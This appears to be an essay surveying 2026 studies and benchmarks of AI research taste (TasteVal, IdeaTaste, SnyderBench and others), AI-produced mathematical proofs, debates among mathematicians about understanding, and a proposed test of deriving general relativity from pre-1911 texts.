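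These failures may have a common cause. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by models concentrate on technical validity and address novelty less than experts' reviews do. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), however, a model judge that compared pairs of AI-generated research reports agreed with individual experts more often than two experts agreed with each other. It also matched the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs. A judge that guessed would match at least 8 about one time in 18. So model judges can be adequate for some comparisons, but a team that relies on one should test it against experts on the same kind of idea, with the same instructions.

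### Good designs for less valuable questions

Whether one research proposal is better than another depends on several judgements, and the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) tested two of them separately in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* They gave 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading figure in the field and Hall's former advisor, as examples of good taste. Each model then made 15 attempts at proposing a study of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited paper by Snyder, without knowing the source of either. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach them more about something important if nobody yet knew the answers.

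The models improved abruptly at research design. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder on design. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which is weak evidence because the two groups may differ in many other ways. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, such as close elections, where similar people or places are treated differently because of chance or an arbitrary rule.

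The result shows that models can now apply the field's current standards well, which people have largely written down, but not that a model would design a better study than Snyder would today. Some of his papers are decades old, and methods in the field have improved since.

On the value of the question, most of the models still lost. Hall and Myers add that the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were more valuable. These two findings may seem to conflict, but they can both be true. Suppose each grader independently prefers Snyder's question 60 per cent of the time. Two graders will then agree on a pair with probability

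0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

which is hardly more than chance, although Snyder wins clearly overall. The test can therefore support a claim about the average, that these models' questions appeal less to graders, without being able to say which particular questions are good.

Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful target in a field like theirs, and that people may value a question partly because a person chose it. The second suggestion fits their experiment poorly, since the graders did not know who had chosen which question. A simpler possibility is that highly cited papers are a hard standard to match. The test included every usable proposal from the models but left out Snyder's ideas that led nowhere, of which there must have been many.

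### Predicting what a field will work on

When experts can't agree on which ideas are best, one can look instead at what research they choose to do. *IdeaTaste* compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with papers that people published in the same four areas of AI research between January and August 2026. The agents searched only the literature available at the end of 2025.

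They measured agreement at two levels. For reading, the overlap between a proposal and a paper is

overlap = works that both cite ÷ works that at least one of them cites

If a paper cites 30 works, a proposal cites 20 and they have 5 in common, the overlap is 5 ÷ 45, or about 0.11. The researchers matched every proposal to its closest paper and every paper to its closest proposal, averaged the overlap in each direction, and combined the two averages so that the score was high only if both were. Otherwise, a thousand nearly identical proposals could score well by resembling the same few papers.

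For ideas, a language model summarised each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model decided which parts of a human paper some proposal shared. Rare agreements counted for more:

weight of a part = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper on it)

If half of all papers match another on the type of contribution, that part has a weight of 1. If only one in 32 matches another on the research plan, the plan has a weight of 5.

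The researchers also scored the 2026 papers against one another and called the result the human level. For ideas it was only 11 to 14 per cent, because two teams seldom have the same idea. The agents reached about 26 per cent of the human level on reading and 18 per cent on ideas, so they covered only about 2 per cent of the ideas in the human papers. Even when agents worked on the same problem as a human paper, they seldom took the same approach. In one example, both people and agents were trying to help an AI model that predicts its surroundings adapt when those surroundings change. The human team updated a small added part of the network, while one agent proposed leaving the network unchanged and looking up stored observations. Having the agents write up to 17 times as many proposals closed little of the gap.

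This comparison favours people in one respect, because someone publishing in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring, which the agents could not search. Four of the six models might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. The two older models could not have, yet they matched more human ideas. None of the six was among the most capable models available in 2026.

A more basic reason to doubt that matching measures taste is that, among the six models, matching more human ideas did not mean getting higher ratings from expert reviewers. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas, but its proposals were rated lowest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the highest ratings despite having some of the lowest matching scores.

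The reviews came from a further test of whether the unmatched proposals were opportunities that people had overlooked. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents without knowing which were proposals and which were human papers. Half of the documents had a match in the other group. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Documents | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers with a match | 50.0 | 69.0 |
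| AI proposals with a match | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| Human papers without a match | 49.0 | 72.4 |
| AI proposals without a match | 37.9 | 46.6 |

If many unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, they should have done at least as well as the matched ones. Their overall rating was about the same, but reviewers thought them less likely to succeed. The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas, which is the most natural reading, though the evidence is not strong. Reviewers identified 86 per cent of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so any prejudice against machines could have affected the scores. The ideas in the human papers had already led to a publication, so high expectations of success are unsurprising. And an opportunity that a whole field has overlooked may look weak to reviewers from that field, as Mendel's work did to the biologists of his time.

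### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Carrying out an idea tests it better than asking reviewers whether it will succeed. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Chenglei Si and two colleagues at Stanford tested ideas for research on language processing, some from experts and some from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had rated the model's ideas higher. The team randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out, with 19 of the ideas coming from experts and 24 from the model. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas had come from.

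| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Expected or actual effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure the team compared. They ended up behind, but with only 43 projects this reversal could be chance. The evidence that their scores fell further is much stronger. Scores given before the projects were carried out only weakly predicted the scores given afterwards, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. These results count against the first expert reviewers as well as the model, because those reviewers had overrated its ideas.

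The people carrying out AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 hours for human ideas, and might have gotten better results with more effort. But reviewers rated the quality of the code, and its faithfulness to the original idea, about equally in both groups. A larger limitation is that the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. It still shows that a model's ideas may impress reviewers before anyone has tried them, then do less well in experiments. Most of the tests described so far measure only reviewers' impressions of untried ideas.

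### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored models on actual results. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but they tested only experiment design and interpretation. They wrote eight AI research tasks and kept them secret so that no model could have seen solutions. They also published a similar task that they did not use in the test. It involves choosing training text from a large collection of unfiltered web pages so that a small language model learns nine languages as well as possible.

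A model that is good at programming might succeed on such tasks without choosing its experiments well. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore divided the work between two roles:

1. The Researcher, either a person or the model under test, describes an experiment in words.
2. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results.
3. The Researcher studies the report and decides what to try next.
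4. They continue until they have used 40 hours on one powerful processor, or five days have passed.

The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder is not told whether it is working for a person or a model. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 fill both roles, it did about as well as when they kept the roles separate, so the separation does not seem to have hurt its performance.

They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Their main measure is

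compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ processor hours the model needs to reach it

The multiplier is 2 if the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20 hours. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. The comparison put the model at a disadvantage in one way, because it measured the average of the model's runs against the best human attempt. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

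The rate of progress depends on the measure. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months. But the quality of their final results, measured on a scale from a weak starting solution to the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no clear acceleration. Both trends can be correct, because late in a project a lot of work brings only a little improvement. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 with each doubling of processor time and reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. A model whose score is always 0.1 higher reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, but after 40 hours it scores 1.1, only 10 per cent better than the expert. The multiplier matters more to a company in a hurry, and final quality to someone who needs the best possible result.

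Jaffe and Sherburn give several good reasons not to call this ability taste without qualification. They chose the problems themselves, so the models never had to decide what was worth solving. They also chose tasks that can be scored reliably, usually in less than ten minutes, whereas researchers often have to work out for themselves what would count as progress. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks and gave no scores during the run, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that drop could be chance, and the experts did not attempt this version, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done. Hall and Myers likewise describe AI research as a much cleaner field than their own.

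The winning experiments were also not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 final submissions by novelty, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. But the experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the tasks may not have needed any. The best experts showed better judgement in one respect. They first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it risked treating chance variation as improvement.

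Jaffe and Sherburn apply their trend to the AI Futures Model, a forecast of how AI might speed up its own development. With their figure, the estimated chance that better research taste alone would make progress accelerate continually rises from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes, among other things, that choosing problems improves as fast as choosing experiments. The results from political science give some reason to doubt this assumption.

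### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from the teams testing different models in different fields. But across the studies, models do best where they get frequent, clear feedback, as when choosing experiments, or where a field has explicit standards, as political scientists have for research design. They do worse where the standard is an expert's unexplained preference. Klein and Kahneman would expect the same of people. The models in TasteVal could correct a bad first guess many times, whereas a model that judges a proposal gets one attempt and never learns the outcome.

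The tests also differ in their human standard, which can be a measurable result from an expert's 40 hours of experiments or a six-minute opinion of a proposal that another expert may not share. A model can therefore fall short of the experts on one of these tests because its judgement is poor, because the experts' preferences are partly arbitrary, or because it has different but equally defensible priorities. Distinguishing between these explanations would require carrying out the rival ideas. Of the five main tests, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* is the only one in which people did this for both AI and human ideas. Si and colleagues have since automated this step, but only for AI research, where a computer can run the whole experiment.

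None of the teams asked a model to choose between explanations that fit the same data, the choice Patel's argument began with. Nearly all of the tests concern what to pursue. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey did rate how probable each hypothesis was, but they did not choose between hypotheses that fitted the evidence equally well, and the standard was the scientists' opinion rather than later evidence. A proper test would need pairs of explanations that fitted the evidence equally well when scientists proposed them, and later evidence that favoured one over the other. Like a test on papers from before 1990, it would also need a model whose training data did not reveal the outcome.

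| Test | What counted as taste | Who or what set the standard | Main result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Choosing the better of two safety proposals | Confident researchers | Best model 60%, people 77% | Whether the preferred research would succeed |
| SnyderBench | Proposing a valuable question and a sound design | Graders comparing proposals with Snyder's papers | Models of 2026 won on design, mostly not on questions | Which particular questions are valuable |
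| *IdeaTaste* | Proposing what a field goes on to do | Papers published in 2026 | 26% of the human level on reading, 18% on ideas | Whether unusual ideas are good |
| *The Ideation-Execution Gap* | Having ideas that hold up in practice | Reviewers of the finished work | AI ideas lost their early lead | How good current models' ideas are |
| TasteVal | Choosing and interpreting experiments | Measured results, against the best expert attempt | Best model 2.3 times as efficient | Whether models can choose the problem |

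## What AI discoveries show about the need for taste

AI systems were already solving famous problems while researchers were still working out how to measure taste in them. They have made the most progress in mathematics, where software can check a proof line by line, so nobody has to judge whether the proof is right.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

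Suppose a mathematician has time for 20 serious attempts in a career and could solve 9 per cent of the problems on a list of 4,000. Choosing blindly would yield about two solutions, so a good sense of which problems are within reach is valuable. Someone who can easily try all 4,000 needs this sense much less, because they can find out which problems they can solve by attempting them. But trying every problem does not show which answers are worth having. The mathematicians who posed the problems had already made that judgement.

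### Finding a route and choosing a goal

One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns colouring the points of a network in which each link has a rule that, for every colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. In some networks, a colouring can satisfy 99 per cent of the rules, while in others no colouring can satisfy more than 1 per cent. The conjecture implies that, with enough colours, telling these two kinds of network apart is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody expects to find a fast method.

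This seemingly minor puzzle settles how well computers can do on many other problems. One is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is just as hard.

Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her expertise makes this good evidence that the model did more than recombine known techniques. But Khot had chosen the goal. He had to see that this question, out of countless others about colouring networks, was worth asking, and other people then spent years finding out how much depended on the answer.

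Finding a proof takes judgement too, since each stage of a long proof offers too many possible next steps to try them all. The mathematician Timothy Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, acknowledges that language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights. So a machine can acquire the judgement needed to find proofs even though nobody has managed to write it down. This weakens any argument for human taste that relies only on taste being tacit.

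The line between route and goal isn't sharp. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem that was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that would make it easy to express. Nobody could have given this task to a machine as a well-posed problem, because posing the problem was most of the work. A list of solved conjectures leaves out almost all such work, so it can't show whether AI systems are good at it.

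Even the decision to work on a famous problem can depend on other people's judgement. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. The day before, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and an Anthropic researcher had published important progress on related questions. According to *数学在被毁灭？* (中国新闻周刊, 2026), Buckmaster accused OpenAI of increasing its effort only after hearing about their work. He also suspected that its model had seen unpublished drafts he had put into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied this, but could not rule out that users' data had contributed indirectly to training. If Buckmaster is right about the timing, people supplied the problem and also gave OpenAI reason to think it could now be solved.

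### Whether understanding is the aim

In a declaration signed in September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists say that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. On this view, the aim is understanding, and solving a problem is both a means to it and a proxy for it. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could "destroy fertile ground".

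*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) explains why the proxy used to work. It distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use. In the past, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true, so logical and intelligible proofs came together. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI gave an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem rather than a solution.

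That is partly a dispute about the word "solution". The question was whether the equations can develop a singularity, a point at which they break down, and they can. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem, said it wanted a proof to provide understanding as well as certainty. De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge the opposite failure, insight without a complete proof. In the twentieth century, William Thurston had a major insight into three-dimensional shapes but published incomplete proofs, and critics complained that this blocked other people's progress.

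The number of manuscripts makes the problem worse, since a mathematician who read one of the 722 every week would need almost fourteen years to finish. In *Why are we even doing all this?* (2026), the physicist Rikab Gambhir satirised the release as a list of obscure facts that nobody can understand. He also brought up Jorge Luis Borges's imagined library, which holds every possible book and so contains every truth, but is almost useless. The comparison is unfair to the manuscripts because they address questions that people had asked, though it would be fairer if machines also began to choose the questions without being able to tell which ones matter.

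The strongest reply to the declaration is from Gowers, who won a Fields Medal himself and agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He also accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve. As a boy he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead discovered what happens when you repeatedly take the differences between successive powers. For the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, the differences are 1, 7, 19, 37, then 6, 12, 18, then 6, 6. This helped him understand the subject much better when he later met it in class. But he denies that understanding is the only right aim. He says mathematicians range from those who value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems to those who value problems mainly because they help them understand, and he thinks this variety has been good for mathematics.

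This reply is a convincing account of what mathematicians want. The medallists' practical worry remains, because people who love solving problems also lose something when a machine solves them first. But the reply makes the declaration less useful as a guide for training AI, since a developer who rewarded only understanding would be taking one side in a disagreement among good mathematicians.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians already build on theorems they have not fully understood, and that their standards of understanding have changed before, as when they accepted computer-assisted proofs. He thinks machine proofs may force people to decide what is worth understanding. That decision is a matter of taste, so his position is closer to the medallists'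 than it sounds.

In the same article, the researcher Levent Doğan complains that universities spent decades rewarding mathematicians for output and cannot blame machines for producing it efficiently. As one remedy, *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for a compelling "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have given it for a new proof. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) suggests relying more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring. If mathematicians kept a record of which explanations they found valuable, developers could train a preference model on it, so a reform meant to protect human judgement might also help to automate it.

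### What Patel's change of mind leaves open

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he thought AI might be only a couple of years, or even months, from matching the best people at AI research. Two years before, he had asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models with such wide knowledge were not connecting ideas from different fields to make discoveries. The new mathematical results show that AI can make such discoveries, and that it doesn't need a feel for deep questions before it can do important work.

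AI has achieved more than Patel grants in saying that progress has been greatest where checking is easy, as with counterexamples. In August, after OpenAI had announced ten major results, Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models were also proving difficult statements. He inferred that they were not yet better than everyone at everything, because, given their speed, they would then have produced many more results. Two months later OpenAI posted the 722 manuscripts.

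None of this answers Patel's original doubt, that many theories fit any given experiment. Developers can use a proof checker to determine whether a proof is correct, so they don't have to choose between theories that fit equally well. AI research, as Patel describes it, mostly avoids this problem too. Mathematicians value many conjectures mainly for the theories they might lead to, whereas an AI company cares whether a new method makes training more efficient, which it can measure. If two explanations of why the method works fit the results equally well, the company can use the method without choosing between them.

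Patel's new argument therefore avoids the problem of taste. He argues that AI speeds up AI research, and that the resulting systems become as good as the best experts in every field, presumably including their judgement. The last step is doubtful. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) takes up an objection from Cindy Wu, who thinks that most of the work lies in turning vague aims into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel answers that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that improvements tend to spread. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

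This is a fair reply if the aim is general ability. It is less clear that greater general ability would also improve judgement about explanations. In Baig and colleagues' test, two of the leading models on practical tasks were near chance at picking the research proposals that experts preferred. The experts may have been wrong, but the result at least shows that one ability does not automatically bring the other.

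### Whether AlphaFold explains anything

Empirical science has no equivalent of a proof checker, but AlphaFold's developers had something close. Nielsen said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AlphaFold's success came mostly from data. Over several decades, scientists spent several billion dollars finding the shapes of about 180,000 proteins by experiment. AlphaFold's developers could score each prediction against a measured shape, so they did not have to choose between explanations. Other people had used taste long before, when they decided protein shapes were worth decades of measurement.

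Patel asked whether AlphaFold is an explanation at all. General relativity explained the shift in Mercury's orbit, though nobody had built the theory to fit it, and he doubted that AlphaFold would similarly explain things beyond what was put into it. Nielsen offered three ways of looking at the question.

The conservative view is that AlphaFold is a useful model but explains nothing, because a good explanation covers a lot with very few adjustable parameters and AlphaFold has a huge number of them. On this view, its success is little evidence about taste in explanations, because it never had to produce an explanation.

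Another possibility is that AlphaFold contains many small explanations that researchers can extract. Nielsen's example is from chess, where some experts think Magnus Carlsen changed his play after researchers published an analysis of the program AlphaZero, though nobody has confirmed it. A chess player can test a borrowed idea by winning with it, but a biologist would have to decide which patterns inside AlphaFold describe proteins and which are accidents of training. That can be hard, as Vafa and colleagues found when their model predicted orbits accurately but its predictions led to several wrong laws of force.

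Nielsen finds it most interesting to treat such models as explanations of a new kind. In 1920 a physicist who arrived at an equation a hundred pages long had to give up. A physicist with modern software can keep working and sometimes gets a simple answer. People may likewise learn to merge large models or distil them into simpler ones. If so, a judge trained on past explanations could mark down a valuable new one for being too complicated. But before calling a model an explanation, we can reasonably require that scientists be able to use it to answer questions it was not trained on, such as why a protein folds as it does or what would happen if they changed part of the protein.

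Some philosophers think that systems like AlphaFold cannot change science deeply, because people build existing concepts into them. Emanuele Ratti argues that machine learning in biology can suggest a new model within a familiar family but cannot revise the underlying concepts, since biologists need those concepts to label the training data. Champion replies in *Strong Novelty Regained* that people can label something without understanding it. For example, seismologists can label where aftershocks occurred and still learn something new about how aftershocks relate to the main earthquake. She seems right that old labels do not rule out new concepts, but in her example people would still have to recognise from the model's predictions that they needed a new concept.

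### Discovery without understanding

If AI systems lack understanding, it is debatable whether they can make discoveries. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject three requirements that other philosophers have proposed for discovery: competence in the field, awareness of the limits of one's own competence, and broad knowledge of the subject.

The requirements do explain some cases. In 1974, farmers digging a well in China struck pieces of the Terracotta Army, but most people would say that they found it rather than made a scientific discovery. The palaeontologists who discovered Tiktaalik, a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals, had worked out where such a fossil was likely to be and searched there for years. But in 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, noticed a small repeating irregularity in the output of a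 radio telescope, which she called "scruff" and could not explain. Other people helped to establish that the signal came from a pulsar, a new kind of star, but she clearly discovered it.

Duede and Friedman propose instead that a discovery either reveals a gap in knowledge, as Bell Burnell's did, or bridges a known one. They do not conclude that AI systems should win prizes, and they leave open whether discovery also has a social condition that AI fails to meet.

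Their example shows that a discoverer need not understand the discovery, but it doesn't show that a discoverer can do without taste. Bell Burnell could have dismissed the scruff as interference, and she was right to keep looking at it. The AI cases in their opening list are protein folding and the problem of packing objects into as few boxes as possible when they arrive one at a time. Both are bridges across gaps that people had already specified. A stronger case for machine taste would be a system that noticed an anomaly nobody had asked about and correctly judged that it deserved a month's work.

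### General relativity from the texts of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test much closer to Patel's puzzle. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The system would start with a great deal. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that, within a small enough region, gravity is indistinguishable from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew about the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. General relativity predicts an extra turn in each orbit of

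6π*GM* ÷ [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)]

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* the planet's average distance and *e* a measure of how stretched its orbit is. For Mercury this adds up to 43 arcseconds a century, the size of the unexplained shift. So a computer could score part of the answer using only evidence from before 1911.

To pass as a proposer, the system would have to write down general relativity. That would remove most doubts about whether a machine can invent a deep explanation, but it would not show that the system preferred the theory for good reasons. The astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had already explained Mercury's orbit within Newton's physics in 1906 by supposing that there was enough dust near the Sun. Under general relativity, starlight bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it passes the Sun, about twice as much as under Newton's theory, but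 Eddington did not measure this until the 1919 eclipse. To test preference, researchers would have to ask the system to rank the two theories and explain its ranking before it saw the eclipse result.

Testers would also have to limit the number of answers a system can give. Suppose a system writes 1,000 theories of gravity and a physicist who knows relativity picks out the right one. Choosing one item from 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, and the physicist has supplied all of them. The test would show that the system can generate good candidates, but the physicist would have made the judgement, with a century of hindsight.

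Even a confident first choice might reflect a general bias toward bold theories. A system that always attributed odd orbits to a flaw in the law of gravity would be right about Mercury but wrong about Uranus, where the cause was an unseen planet. A system with good judgement would get both cases right, so researchers could also give the same kind of system the texts available in 1845 and ask about Uranus.

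Leaked knowledge could spoil the test in several ways. An old book may have a modern preface, or a library may have misdated a newer book. Developers usually train a model to answer questions with examples written by present-day people or models, which could introduce modern ideas. Asking only about Mercury also gives away which anomaly matters. In 1911 the Moon and Encke's comet were also straying from their predicted paths, and both turned out to have mundane causes, the Earth's uneven rotation and jets of gas from the comet. Researchers can check for leaks by asking about later events, such as the war that began in 1914, but a model that can't answer those questions might still have been trained on a misdated physics textbook.

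Daniel Göttlich and colleagues at the universities of Zurich and Cologne have built a family of models of this kind, called Ranke-4B, trained from scratch on dated historical texts. The earliest version's training text ends in 1913, two years before general relativity. They built the models to study how people of the time saw the world, not to rediscover physics. Each has 4 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. If such a model failed to derive relativity, the cause might be its size or the shortage of old text rather than a lack of taste.

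Patel suggests a harder version as one measure of AI progress, asking how fast a system that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. It would know nothing of Mercury's anomaly or the theory of electromagnetism that led Einstein to special relativity. Reading alone probably wouldn't be enough, so researchers would have to let the system request observations and experiments. The test would then also measure whether the system knew what to look for.
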